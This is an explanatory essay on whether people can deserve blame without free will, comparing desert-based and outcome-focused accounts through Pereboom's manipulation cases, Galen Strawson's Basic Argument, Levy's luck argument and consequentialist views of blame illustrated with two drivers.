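# Moral judgement without free will: what a deterministic account of behaviour offers and what it would cost

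## What are the two accounts, and what would make one a better guide?

Philosophers call a person morally responsible for an action when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. In the traditional account, people are responsible because they have free will and control what they do, so those who knowingly do wrong deserve blame and perhaps punishment. A minority of philosophers and some scientists defend a rival account, based on the claim that human behaviour has causes nobody ultimately controls. They conclude that nobody deserves to suffer for a wrong, and that we should respond to wrongdoers in whatever way does the most good.

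Suppose two drivers each hit a cyclist and cause the same injury, a broken leg. One driver is drunk and took the car despite two earlier warnings about drinking and driving. The other is sober and healthy but has the first seizure of her life at the wheel, with nothing beforehand to suggest it might happen. Hardly anyone would treat the two drivers alike, and neither account implies that we should.

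On the free-will account, he deserves blame because he knew the risk and chose to run it, while she does not because she chose nothing. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) discusses pleas such as "He couldn't help it", which show only that a particular injury was not one to resent and leave the person's standing as a responsible adult intact. Her case fits that pattern. In Strawson's example, someone treads on your hand. It may hurt just as much if they stumbled while trying to help you, but you resent it far more if they did it out of contempt.

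The deterministic account looks instead at what blame could do. Moritz Schlick put the idea bluntly in 1930, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*: to ask who is responsible is to ask about "the correct point of application of the motive". J. J. C. Smart held a similar view in 1961. To call someone responsible, for Smart, is to suppose that he would have held back if he had had a motive to. Blame, or the loss of his licence, can give the drunk driver such a motive, and other drinkers may take the hint. No amount of blame prevents a first seizure. (Schlick did not deny free will. He thought freedom was just the absence of compulsion, which determinism leaves in place. But someone who does deny it can use the same reasoning.)

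So the accounts agree about the two drivers as described, but they can differ if the story changes. Suppose the crash leaves the drunk driver unable ever to drive again, he is already as sorry as a person can be, and nobody else will hear what becomes of him. He still deserves blame under the free-will account, but under the deterministic account there may be no reason left to make him feel any worse.

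### Desert and what it licenses

Only *basic desert* remains in the changed story. Pereboom's *Free Will* defines it, roughly, as the idea that a person who does something he knows is wrong deserves painful blame or punishment just because he did it, and not because the blame will have good results or because people would agree to a rule requiring it. People deserve praise for good deeds in the same way. Pereboom, a leading sceptic, illustrates the idea with a case adapted from Kant. A man on an isolated island murders everyone else there, and his hatred is so ingrained that he will never reform. Nobody is left to protect or deter, and there is no society whose rules could matter. Many people still feel that he deserves severe punishment, and in this case that feeling can only be about basic desert.

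Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas defend a weaker notion of desert. They think judges and friends should go on speaking of what people deserve, because a practice that includes such talk works better than the alternatives. This kind of desert rests on the results of the practice as a whole. A person can therefore use the word "deserve" every day without believing in basic desert, which is one reason people arguing about this subject so often misunderstand each other.

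*Retributivism* holds that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it. Walen (2014), in *Retributive Justice*, sets out three commitments. Those who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve proportionate punishment; it is right or good in itself for a legitimate authority to impose it; and nobody may punish people who do not deserve it, or punish anyone disproportionately. Walen tests the intuition that wrongdoers deserve punishment with the case of a convicted rapist who has since become too ill to be violent and has enough money to live without crime. A judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice and publish faked footage of him in prison clothes, so that the public believes he is suffering. He would be no danger to future victims and the footage would still deter other offenders, but many people find the sentence unjust.

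An *outcome-focused response* is justified by what it will achieve, such as protection, reform or reconciliation. Someone who accepts only such responses has to say either that the island sentence is acceptable or that it is bad for a reason other than what the offender deserves, for instance because it deceives the public or does nothing for the victim.

Much everyday blame occurs outside the courts, through what Strawson called *reactive attitudes*, feelings such as resentment, gratitude and hurt that we have in response to the good or ill will people show us. He contrasted these with the *objective attitude*, in which we see someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. We tend to adopt the objective attitude towards very young children and the severely deranged, and can adopt it briefly towards anyone. Strawson doubted that believing in determinism could or should make us adopt it permanently.

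### What determinism is, and which free will is in dispute

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism and predictability, with which people often confuse it. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what we do. Under determinism, our actions are among the causes of what happens: if the drunk driver had left the car at home, he would not have hit the cyclist. Determinism also doesn't mean that anyone could predict the accident. Small differences in starting conditions can grow until no calculator inside the world could track them, even if the laws allow only one outcome.

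"Free will" is harder to define because the phrase has several respectable meanings. Pereboom distinguishes four: the ability to do otherwise, the ability to act without being determined by causes beyond one's control, the ability to act on reasons, and the control a person needs to be morally responsible. Pereboom chooses the last, specifically the control needed to deserve blame or praise in the basic sense, because it divides the camps most cleanly. The other meanings mark the disagreement less clearly, since practically everyone grants that people can respond to reasons, some defenders of free will think we can manage without freedom from determining causes, and the ability to do otherwise is a separate controversy. From here on, "free will" means the control needed for basic desert.

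With the term fixed, four main positions come into view.

| Position | Is determinism true? | Could we have free will if it were? | Do we have free will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Need not decide | Yes | Yes |
| Libertarianism | No | No | Yes |
| Hard determinism | Yes | No | No |
| Hard incompatibilism | Need not decide | No | No |

Libertarianism here is unrelated to the political view of that name. Hard determinists and hard incompatibilists are both *responsibility sceptics*, which means they deny that anyone is ever responsible in the sense that involves basic desert. The "deterministic account" is a loose name for the sceptical side, because a compatibilist can believe in determinism as firmly as any sceptic and still think the drunk driver deserves blame.

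Most philosophers are compatibilists. In the most recent large survey, PhilPapers' 2020 *Free will* results, 59.2% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% towards libertarianism and 11.2% towards there being no free will. In a comparison with the 2009 survey, the share for no free will fell from 12.2% to 10.0%. The survey question did not define "free will", so a philosopher who takes it to mean the ability to act on reasons could choose compatibilism while seriously doubting basic desert. The 11% may well understate how many share the sceptics' main conclusion.

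Scientists have also argued against free will, including the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky in his much-publicised *Determined* (2023). In a review of the book, Fischer describes Sapolsky as trying to correct our beliefs that we are free, morally responsible and even active agents. Denying that we are active agents goes further than philosophical sceptics usually do. They tend to accept that people deliberate and choose, and deny only that this makes anyone deserve praise or blame.

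### Why chance does not help

The sceptics' case need not depend on determinism. Hard determinism fitted the age of Newtonian physics, but it has few defenders now, largely because many people think quantum mechanics has put universal determinism in doubt. Pereboom notes that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, such as David Bohm's hidden-variable theory and Hugh Everett's many worlds, while others, in which quantum states collapse at random, are not. Physicists have not settled on one. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* with more than 1,100 responses. Many worlds drew 15%, Bohm's theory 7% and spontaneous collapse 4%. The largest group, 36%, chose the Copenhagen interpretation, on which an unobserved particle's properties are unfixed until someone measures them.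 Only 24% of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The survey did not ask about determinism directly.

Most present-day sceptics about free will do not wait for physicists to settle whether determinism is true, partly because chance among particles may never affect a decision. Engineers build bridges without worrying about quantum events, and brains may be similar. Pereboom observes that if everything a person did were 99.9% probable given what came before, indeterminism would be true but would make no practical difference.

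The more important reason is that chance would not give us the missing control even if it did affect our decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) makes this point with Peter van Inwagen's thought experiment, in which God rolls history back to a moment before an undetermined decision and lets it run again. In the drunk driver's case, each replay starts as he stands by the car with the keys in his hand. In some replays he drives and in others he calls a taxi. Yet up to that decision everything about him is the same in every replay, including his character, how much he has drunk and his memory of the two warnings, so nothing about him seems to settle what he does. If he drives, he is unlucky in something like the way a person is unlucky with dice, and it is hard to see how that could make him more blameworthy than if his driving had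 been inevitable.

Some libertarians reply that the person himself, rather than any event inside him, settles what he does, though sceptics object that this fits poorly with our best physics. Compatibilists can accept the point about chance and deny that necessity threatens free will. A sceptic therefore needs separate arguments against libertarians and compatibilists, and hard incompatibilism rests on both. The physicist and philosopher Sean Carroll (2026) says that "Determinism and free will are two completely different questions" when introducing his interview with a prominent hard incompatibilist in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*.

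### The responsibility that sceptics keep

Someone can deny basic desert without denying responsibility altogether, because "responsibility" has several senses. Both drivers are causally responsible for a broken leg, in the way a fallen branch is responsible for a damaged roof, and neither side disputes this. Caruso and Pereboom's *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* gives a longer list of senses, three of which matter here.

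*Attributability* concerns whether an action reflects who the person is. Unlike a seizure, driving drunk after two warnings reveals something about a man's character, namely how lightly he takes other people's safety. Caruso and Pereboom give the example of Einstein, who told an interviewer in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing because forces beyond our control determine everything. We can agree with him about credit and still call him an extraordinarily original thinker.

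*Answerability* means being open to a demand for reasons. We can ask the drunk driver why he decided to take the car and whether he thinks that was right. It makes no sense to ask the other driver this, because she decided nothing. If his answer is poor, we can ask him to apologise or change his habits. Pereboom justifies such requests by the aims of protecting people in future, repairing relationships and helping the wrongdoer become better. All of this requires the driver to be able to respond to reasons, and the sceptics never denied that he can.

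The philosopher Bruce Waller's *take-charge responsibility* means taking on a task and seeing it through. The woman who had the seizure can take charge of her condition from now on, and the man can take charge of his drinking. Saul Smilansky has objected that taking responsibility brings moral responsibility with it. The Stanford encyclopedia's survey of scepticism answers with the example of a conference organiser whose event fails because a snowstorm grounds the speakers. She did take charge, and most of us would not blame her. Sceptics say she would not be to blame even if the event failed because she was lazy, since laziness too has causes outside a person's control. Intuition does not support this second claim, so readers need to have accepted the sceptical argument already to agree with it.

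Sceptics reject *accountability*, at least where it means that a wrongdoer deserves resentment, indignation or retribution. They give up less than "nobody is responsible" suggests. But anger at the drunk driver usually includes the thought that he deserves it, and sceptics want us to drop that thought.

### Four tests

One account could be a better guide than the other by several measures, and it may do well by one and badly by another.

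One test of each account is whether its assumptions are true. The free-will account assumes that people have the control basic desert requires, and sceptics of every kind hold that nobody has shown this. The outcome-focused account assumes that blame, treatment or restraint has the effects claimed for it, and that good effects are enough to justify imposing on someone. A harmful belief can be true, so the consequences of talking as if we had free will would be a weak reason on their own to reject it. Carroll's impression was that Gregg Caruso, the guest in that interview, wants to reject free will for this reason. But Caruso and Pereboom also argue that we lack the control in question, and that argument has to be met separately.

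A guide should also help people decide what to do. A judge who sentences the drunk driver in proportion to the wrong still has to decide how much punishment that means, and Walen lists proportionality among the notions that remain contested. To do the most good instead, the judge would need evidence about what works and a way to choose when protection and reconciliation conflict. The driver, before he sets off, needs guidance more than the judge does. An account that advised only people responding to wrongs, and not those about to commit them, would leave out much of morality.

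Both sides also appeal to fairness. Sceptics think it deeply unjust to make people suffer for what was ultimately beyond their control. Their critics worry about people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the public wrongly believed that the driver who had the seizure was drunk. Blaming her publicly might then deter drunk driving as well as blaming the drunk driver would, and a view that looks only to results seems to have trouble explaining why we must not do it. Pereboom answers by allowing forward-looking blame only for people who have in fact acted wrongly, but it is an open question whether a sceptic can justify that restriction.

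Finally, people have to be able to live by the account, and the effects of doing so matter. Strawson thought our involvement with one another was too deep-rooted for a theory to dislodge. Caruso argues in *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026) that we would live better without believing in free will, with less moral anger and more compassion. Others fear that losing the belief would worsen behaviour and damage relationships. Psychologists can test some of the predictions in these claims, but the results could not settle who is right about free will. If doubting free will made people cheat, that would be a reason to be careful about spreading the doubt, but not evidence that the doubt was mistaken.

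## Do the causes behind our actions show that nobody deserves to suffer?

The drunk driver deserves to suffer, in the basic sense, only if he had the control this requires. Sceptics have three main arguments that nobody ever has such control. Derk Pereboom compares ordinary people with a man whose decisions neuroscientists control. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that we would need to have created ourselves to have the required control. (He is P. F. Strawson's son, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.) Neil Levy, in *Hard Luck*, argues that luck leaves us too little control. Pereboom aims his argument at people who think free will can survive determinism, while Galen Strawson and Levy mean theirs to work whether or not determinism is true.

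### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Many people's first worry about determinism is that it would leave nobody able to do otherwise. Pereboom puts little weight on this because of a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one such example, a woman is considering doing something wrong, and a neuroscientist is ready to make her do it if she shows any sign of backing out. She goes ahead on her own, so he never intervenes. She could not have avoided doing it, yet she still seems to be to blame. Pereboom concludes, according to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, that whether someone is to blame depends on how the action came about.

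Compatibilists can agree with him so far. They think some causes excuse people and others do not, and they have tried to say which. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's answer is *reasons-responsiveness*, the ability to recognise reasons and to adjust one's conduct to them. Roughly, we ask what the process that produced an action would have produced if the reasons had been different. If the drunk driver would have called a taxi had he seen a police car at the end of his road, then his decision responded to at least some reasons. The other driver would have had his seizure with or without the police car. This contrast is compatible with determinism, since the drunk driver could have been bound to drive that night and still be someone who would have called a taxi if he had seen the police.

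Pereboom therefore invents a killer who meets Fischer and Ravizza's condition and several others. Professor Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. He would not have decided to do it if he had expected worse consequences for himself. Selfishness is in character for him, and his desire to kill her is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by that desire, which is Frankfurt's test of acting freely. He can govern himself by moral reasons, as he usually does when he has little to gain by ignoring them. Pereboom tells four versions of the story, and all of this is true in each.

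In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have decided this otherwise. In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that decades later, in these circumstances, he is bound to decide to kill her. In Case 3, Plum's community trained him to be this selfish before he was old enough to prevent or change the training. In Case 4, he has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision through the same brain processes.

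The argument then runs:

1. Plum does not deserve blame, in the basic sense, in Case 1.
2. Nothing that changes between one case and the next could explain why he would deserve blame in the later case but not in the earlier one.
3. So Plum does not deserve blame in Case 4.
4. The best explanation of why he is blameless in all four cases is that causes beyond his control determined his decision.
5. So nobody deserves blame for a decision that such causes determined.

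Between Cases 1 and 2 the main change is the length of time between the programming and the murder, and it would be odd if forty years made Plum guilty when a few seconds did not. Between Cases 3 and 4 the other people drop out. Pereboom tests whether they matter by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by accident and has no designer. Plum seems just as blameless. (Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen's "Mr Puppet", a criminal whom scientists designed to be one, is a relative of Plum in Case 2.)

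### Is manipulation different, or is Plum guilty all along?

Compatibilists can reply in two ways, which philosophers call the soft line and the hard line. A *soft-line* reply is that manipulation excuses people in a way that ordinary causes do not. Shoemaker, in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a review of Pereboom's book of the same name, asks whether killing White is in character for Plum. If Plum cares about not hurting people, and his selfishness normally goes no further than cuddling his dog when he ought to be doing something else, then the button has made him act out of character, and we may well excuse him. In Cases 2 to 4, Plum has no gentler character to override, so the excuse does not apply. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and argues that what Plum does under direct manipulation is not an exercise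 of intentional agency at all.

The usual answer is to change the example so that the excuse no longer applies. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, discuss Alfred Mele's example of Ernie. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man who brings it about. Nobody tampers with Ernie after that, and he has no earlier character to displace. If he still seems blameless, displacement cannot be what excuses him. A compatibilist might say that Diana's plan excuses him, but many people would also excuse Natalie, whose case involves no plan. She is a kind woman whose values change overnight because of a freak electromagnetic storm, and she kills her neighbour the next day.

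A stubborn compatibilist could say that either a planner, as in Ernie's case, or a sudden change of values, as in Natalie's, is enough to excuse someone. To answer this, Pereboom needs someone with neither, such as a Plum whom the accidental machine programmed at birth. But that Plum is hard to distinguish from anyone with unlucky genes, and he is much less obviously blameless. Stephen Kearns makes a similar argument. If manipulation excuses Plum, Case 4 is different because it involves no manipulation. If something else excuses him, sceptics should be able to find people who seem blameless under determinism without being manipulated. Kearns describes several people who are determined but not manipulated, and they do not seem blameless.

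Compatibilists who take the *hard line* say that Plum deserves blame even in Case 1. Frankfurt is committed to this in nearly every standard case, because he thinks responsibility depends only on what goes on in a person's head around the time of the action, not on where it came from. This is hard to believe, but compatibilists have tried to make it more plausible. Fischer suggests that we are noticing Plum's loss of autonomy, and he thinks a person can lack autonomy and still be responsible. Michael McKenna points to new parents and religious converts, some of whom report that their values changed drastically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. We do not normally excuse what they do afterwards.

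McKenna also reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts with Case 4, where he says an open-minded person has no decisive reason to think Plum blameless. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, that person should be just as undecided about Case 1. Pereboom answers that a really open-minded person will let a clear case help to settle an unclear one, so the argument should run from Case 1 to Case 4. Pereboom seems right that an undecided person should use good evidence this way, but McKenna doubts that the evidence is good, because our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and may not be reliable about remote-controlled brains. Shoemaker thinks that if killing White was in character for Plum all along, the button only nudged him, and we would still tend to hold him accountable.

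Patrick Todd's version of the argument needs only the weaker premise that a manipulated man is less to blame than he would otherwise be, even if he is not blameless. If Diana's manipulation makes Ernie less blameworthy, and his case does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary determinism, then determinism reduces everyone's blame. Todd thinks this would refute compatibilism. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept the reduction, though doing so would concede something to the sceptics about how much wrongdoers deserve.

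### Would we have to create ourselves?

Galen Strawson calls his argument the Basic Argument. In shortened form it is:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way you are, you must have deliberately chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
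4. To make that choice, you must already have had some preferences and values to choose by, and you must be ultimately responsible for those too.
5. That would require a still earlier choice, made by still earlier values, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

The argument is consistent with people being able to change. The drunk driver might have given up alcohol after the second warning. But whether and how he tried, and how far he succeeded, would have depended on what he was already like, and he would not have been responsible for any part that chance played. Strawson reports that only two of the students he discussed the argument with in fifteen years rejected it. Many professional philosophers find it too quick, or irrelevant.

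Critics of Strawson's Basic Argument most often object that it sets an impossible standard that desert does not require. Before we blame people, we ask whether they are normal adults who knew what they were doing and whether anything compelled them, not whether they created themselves. A cook can be responsible for a soup although she did not create the vegetables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of scepticism, the argument's defenders reply that they do not require control over every factor behind an action, but find it hard to believe that a person could be responsible when *none* of the factors was up to them. The soup example differs because the cook chose her vegetables, whereas nobody chose the mind with which they made their first choices.

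In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson describes ultimate responsibility as the kind that could make punishment fair without any practical justification, which is very close to basic desert. He also describes it as the kind that would make it intelligible for hell to be a just punishment. That description makes his standard look extravagant, because someone can think that nobody could deserve hell and still think that the drunk driver deserves an unpleasant few months. Strawson grants in the same essay that people are fully responsible for what they do in an important everyday sense, even though they did not make themselves. He denies only that this everyday responsibility could make punishment just without a practical justification. When he imagines an opponent who insists that it could, he says they "may have reached the end of argument".

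Common sense does not settle whether people must have created their own character to be responsible for what they do. Strawson quotes the historian E. H. Carr, who held that normal adults are responsible for their own personality, and Kant, who thought that a person must have made himself good or evil to be either. But Strawson also describes an experience that points the other way. You arrive at a shop to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note, and someone on the steps is collecting for Oxfam. You are fully aware of the choice, and you seem to be entirely responsible for what you do next, without first asking where your character came from. Strawson thinks this feeling is mistaken, because your character determines which reasons you act on. Hartman (2018), in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that our ordinary ideas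 partly support the demand for self-creation and partly contradict it, and that this makes Strawson's Basic Argument unpersuasive. If he is right, sceptics cannot simply call the demand obvious, nor can their opponents call it absurd.

### Luck in character and luck in the moment

Levy's argument starts from a definition. For something to be lucky for you, it must matter to you and be outside your direct control. It must also meet one of two further conditions. Either it could easily have turned out otherwise, as with a lottery win, or it varies among the people we compare you with, as when a child is far cleverer than her classmates. *Constitutive luck* is luck in a person's traits and dispositions. *Present luck* is luck around the time of the action, such as a passing mood, a moment of distraction or a thought that happens to come to mind. The "luck pincer" is then short:

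1. Every morally significant act involves constitutive luck, present luck or both.
2. Each kind of luck rules out moral responsibility.
3. So nobody is morally responsible for any morally significant act.

The drunk driver may have been born with a reckless temperament, and he might have handed over his keys if a friend had phoned at the right moment. Compatibilists who think a person's history matters, such as Fischer and Ravizza, can reply that adults have had years to work on their temperaments and take responsibility for them by doing so. In *Luck and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, Levy argues that present luck defeats this reply because "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". On his account, each step in that work came either from the character the person started with or from the circumstances of the moment.

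Compatibilists like Frankfurt, who think a person's history is irrelevant to moral responsibility, don't need that reply. Levy argues against them that ignorance often excuses wrongdoers. A sixteenth-century surgeon who killed a patient by operating with dirty hands was not to blame, because nobody knew about germs. Levy thinks much wrongdoing is similar, because people act on moral beliefs that they acquired by luck and have no reason of their own to doubt. This may excuse someone who grew up among people with terrible values, but it is harder to apply to a man who has had two warnings.

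Hill rejects both premises in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, arguing that some morally significant events involve no luck and that luck does not always remove responsibility. Levy's definition of luck gives some support to the first objection, because under it a trait that nearly everyone shares is not lucky, and nearly every adult can understand a warning about drinking and driving. A sceptic may answer that the driver did not choose to have that ability, however common it is. That is true, but it is Galen Strawson's objection, and describing it in terms of luck adds little.

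Levy's argument is more troubling for compatibilists who take the soft line on Plum. If they excuse him because of how he acquired his character, they accept that a bad enough history can excuse someone, and they must explain why an ordinary unlucky childhood does not. Hard-liners avoid this problem, but only because they blame Plum.

### Would it help if our choices were undetermined?

Libertarians can agree that Plum is blameless in Case 4 and say that we are not like him, because nothing determines our free choices. Robert Kane thinks that people shape their own characters when they struggle between duty and desire and the outcome of their effort is undetermined. They can then be responsible for what they later do because of those characters. Kane therefore accepts that we must be responsible for what we are in order to be responsible for what we do, and he thinks we can be. Galen Strawson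 asks how indeterminism helps. If my effort could have gone either way and happens to improve my character, "why am I not merely lucky?"

Pereboom's *disappearing agent* objection is a more exact form of this worry. For example, a woman's moral reasons for a decision might be exactly as strong as her selfish reasons against it. Many libertarians hold that only events, such as her having a certain desire, cause decisions. In this case those events leave the decision about 50% probable and nothing else influences it, so nothing about her settles which way it goes. Mark Balaguer replies that she can author and control a "torn" decision like this precisely because it is wholly undetermined, but she might not have settled the decision even if nothing else did.

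McCall and Lowe, in *The Determinists Have Run Out of Luck*, deny that every choice must be either necessary or a fluke, since people can make undetermined choices for reasons. Their argument has some merit. If the drunk driver takes a taxi, he does it because of the warnings, and if he drives, he does it to get home quickly. His reason explains the choice he makes, but not why he made it *rather than* the other, which Levy thinks a theory of responsibility has to explain. *Agent-Causation, Explanation, and Akrasia* (2015), a critical review of Levy's book, disputes this requirement.

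Agent-causal libertarians say that the person himself, as a whole and lasting thing, causes the decision, and that nothing causes him to do so. The agent does not disappear, because he settles the matter. Galen Strawson objects that the agent must still decide as he does because of what he is like, which starts the regress again. An agent-causalist can reply that a person's character inclines him towards a choice without making it inevitable. Pereboom, unlike Strawson, grants that agent causation would give us the control we need, but he doubts that we have it.

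His doubt comes from physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a free decision that changes the brain would either break them or match their predictions by an extraordinary coincidence. Probabilistic laws do not remove the problem. If the physical part of each of a large number of possible actions has a probability of 0.32, given what came before, the laws lead us to expect about 32% of those actions to occur. But if free agents settle each case for themselves, we would have no reason to expect their choices to keep matching that figure. Libertarians could say instead that free choices depart from these probabilities, but they would then need evidence that human brains break statistical laws that hold elsewhere.

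Mele's manipulation cases are a problem for libertarians too. In De Marco and Cyr's variant, manipulators turn a gentle woman called Paru into a potential killer overnight. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint, and she kills the first neighbour. Most of us would probably excuse her, although nothing determined her choice. A compatibilist can take this as a sign that determinism was never what excused Plum, while a sceptic may see it as a sign that neither determinism nor its absence gives people the control they need.

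### Why sceptics rarely appeal to Libet

The best-known scientific case against free will plays little part in this argument. In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it and to report when they became aware of intending to move. The reported intention came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a build-up of electrical activity in the brain, the *readiness potential*, had begun 350 to 400 milliseconds before the intention. Libet concluded that the conscious intention came too late to be the real cause of the movement. Later, John-Dylan Haynes and his colleagues used brain scans to predict, up to ten seconds before people were aware of choosing, which hand they would use to press a button. The predictions were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

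Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, reject this argument, although they share its conclusion. Following Mele, they point out that the early activity may be only an urge or a preparation, in which case the decision could still be conscious and still cause the movement. They also borrow an objection from Eddy Nahmias. Libet's volunteers had already formed a conscious intention to flex at some point when they heard the instructions, and carrying it out may not have required a fresh decision, just as we don't need one for each turn of the wheel when we drive. Levy adds that if being free required us to start all our actions consciously, we would have to control the system that does the controlling, and then control that too, which nobody could do whatever the experiments showed. Compatibilists and nearly all libertarians already accept that unconscious events are among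 the causes of every free action.

### What each side has to deny

Each argument leaves a defender of basic desert with a different claim to reject.

| Argument | What a compatibilist must deny | What a libertarian must deny |
|---|---|---|
| Four cases | That Plum is blameless in Case 1, or that nothing relevant changes by Case 4 | Nothing, since libertarians can agree that Plum is blameless in Case 4 |
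| Basic Argument | That we must be responsible for what we are to be responsible for what we do | The same claim, or else, like Kane, that nobody can make himself in the way required |
| Luck | That every morally significant act involves luck, or that luck always rules out responsibility | The same as the compatibilist, and in particular that an undetermined choice is merely lucky |

Compatibilists can make these denials without contradicting themselves, but they have to accept that people can deserve to suffer for acts whose causes all lie ultimately outside their control. Sceptics reject that claim, so they have to deny that the ability to respond to reasons is enough for basic desert. They must also deny that we are agent causes, and Pereboom's grounds for that denial could change if physics did. Some sceptics think they don't need to be certain, because serious doubt about whether people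 deserve to suffer would already be a reason not to make them suffer on that basis.

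## How would blame work if only its results could justify it?

Suppose the sceptics are right and the drunk driver does not deserve to suffer. On Moritz Schlick's account of responsibility, people would still have a reason to blame him, as long as blame could change what he does next. Schlick thought that hurting people in revenge was close to barbaric. Sofia Bonicalzi explains in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?* (2024) that he saw punishment as a kind of education for the offender and anyone who might copy him, so that asking who is responsible means asking whom we should educate.

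This settles several ordinary questions about blame. Even if a man inherited his violent tendencies from a great-grandfather, Schlick does not hold the great-grandfather responsible, because we can't work out how much he contributed and usually can't influence him. If someone commits a crime under threat, we blame the person who made the threat, because we want to change that person's behaviour. We are reluctant to punish people with serious mental illnesses because promises and threats would not change what they do.

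Schlick also thought that responsibility would make no sense without causes, since no reward or penalty could shape an uncaused choice. This argument does not establish determinism, because, as Karl Popper objected, there are possibilities between determinism and pure chance. A fine that only made drunk driving less likely would still be worth imposing.

J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian, who held that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. In his part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he discusses the nursery rhyme in which a horse loses its shoe for want of a nail, which leads to a lost battle and the fall of the kingdom. A. N. Prior had objected that utilitarians must hold the blacksmith responsible for the loss of the kingdom. Smart replies that the idea of *the* responsibility is nonsense, and that we should ask instead "Whom would it be useful to blame?"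 The blacksmith had no reason to think so much would depend on one nail, and blaming him heavily might make him neurotic and lead him to shoe even more horses badly. If the battle was lost because the general got drunk, it would be useful to blame the general a great deal.

Smart relies here on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's distinction between the usefulness of an act and the usefulness of praising or blaming it. An enemy submarine commander may do terrible harm because he is so brave and skilful. A sailor who captures him may still do well to praise him, because the sailor's crewmates will then try to be as brave.

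In a later book, Smart (1984) compares two people who act at gunpoint. One is carrying a charity's money and hands it to a robber. The other is a secret agent who gives the enemy the names of his colleagues. Each does what he most wants to do given his options, and would have done otherwise if he had wanted to. Yet we are much more willing to blame the agent. Smart's explanation is that blaming him may help other agents resist such threats, while nobody gains if couriers learn to die for a bag of money. This fits the cases well, but so does the explanation that betraying your colleagues to their deaths is much worse than handing over some money.

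### Laziness, cancer and the two drivers

Scott Alexander's *Diseased thinking* (2010), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same approach to conditions such as obesity and alcoholism. His main example is Sandy, who is very overweight. Her husband tells her to stop eating like a pig, while her doctor says the cause is mostly genetic and recommends a pill. They seem to disagree about whether obesity is a disease. Alexander thinks people care about this because they believe victims of disease deserve sympathy and people who make bad choices deserve condemnation. He rejects this contrast because he considers every condition biological, from brain tumours to poor taste in music. However, praise, criticism and reflection can improve a person's taste in music but have no effect on a tumour.

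Alexander therefore proposes that we condemn people for a condition if doing so would make it sufficiently less common to justify the hurt feelings, and otherwise sympathise. Telling a lazy person "Get up and do some work, you worthless bum" might cure the laziness. (But a person who does no work because he already feels worthless may do even less after hearing this.) Shouting at a cancer patient for letting her cells divide would only make her miserable. At the end of the essay, Alexander states a stricter version of the rule, which can give different answers: we should blame people where blame and stigma are *the most useful* methods of cure or prevention.

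Suppose, using invented figures, that the drunk driver has a 4% chance this year of a crash that would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 4% of 100, or 4 units. Condemning him has a downside of 1 unit, mostly his own distress, and cuts the risk to 2.5%. Treating his drinking has a downside of 1.5 units and cuts the risk to 1%. The woman who had the seizure also has a 4% risk of a crash, but condemning her would not reduce it.

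| Driver | Response | Cost of response | Risk of a crash | Expected loss from a crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk | None | 0 | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| Drunk | Condemnation | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Drunk | Treatment | 1.5 | 1% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Seizures | None | 0 | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| Seizures | Condemnation | 1 | 4% | 4 | 5 |

Condemning the woman would distress her and prevent nothing, so we should not do it. This excuses her, as we usually would, without asking what she deserves. For the drunk driver, condemnation is better than nothing, which satisfies the first version of Alexander's rule. On the stricter version, we should treat him instead. Doing both would be no better than treatment alone. After treatment, only 1 unit of expected loss remains, and condemnation adds 1 unit of its own, so it would have to remove all the remaining risk just to break even.

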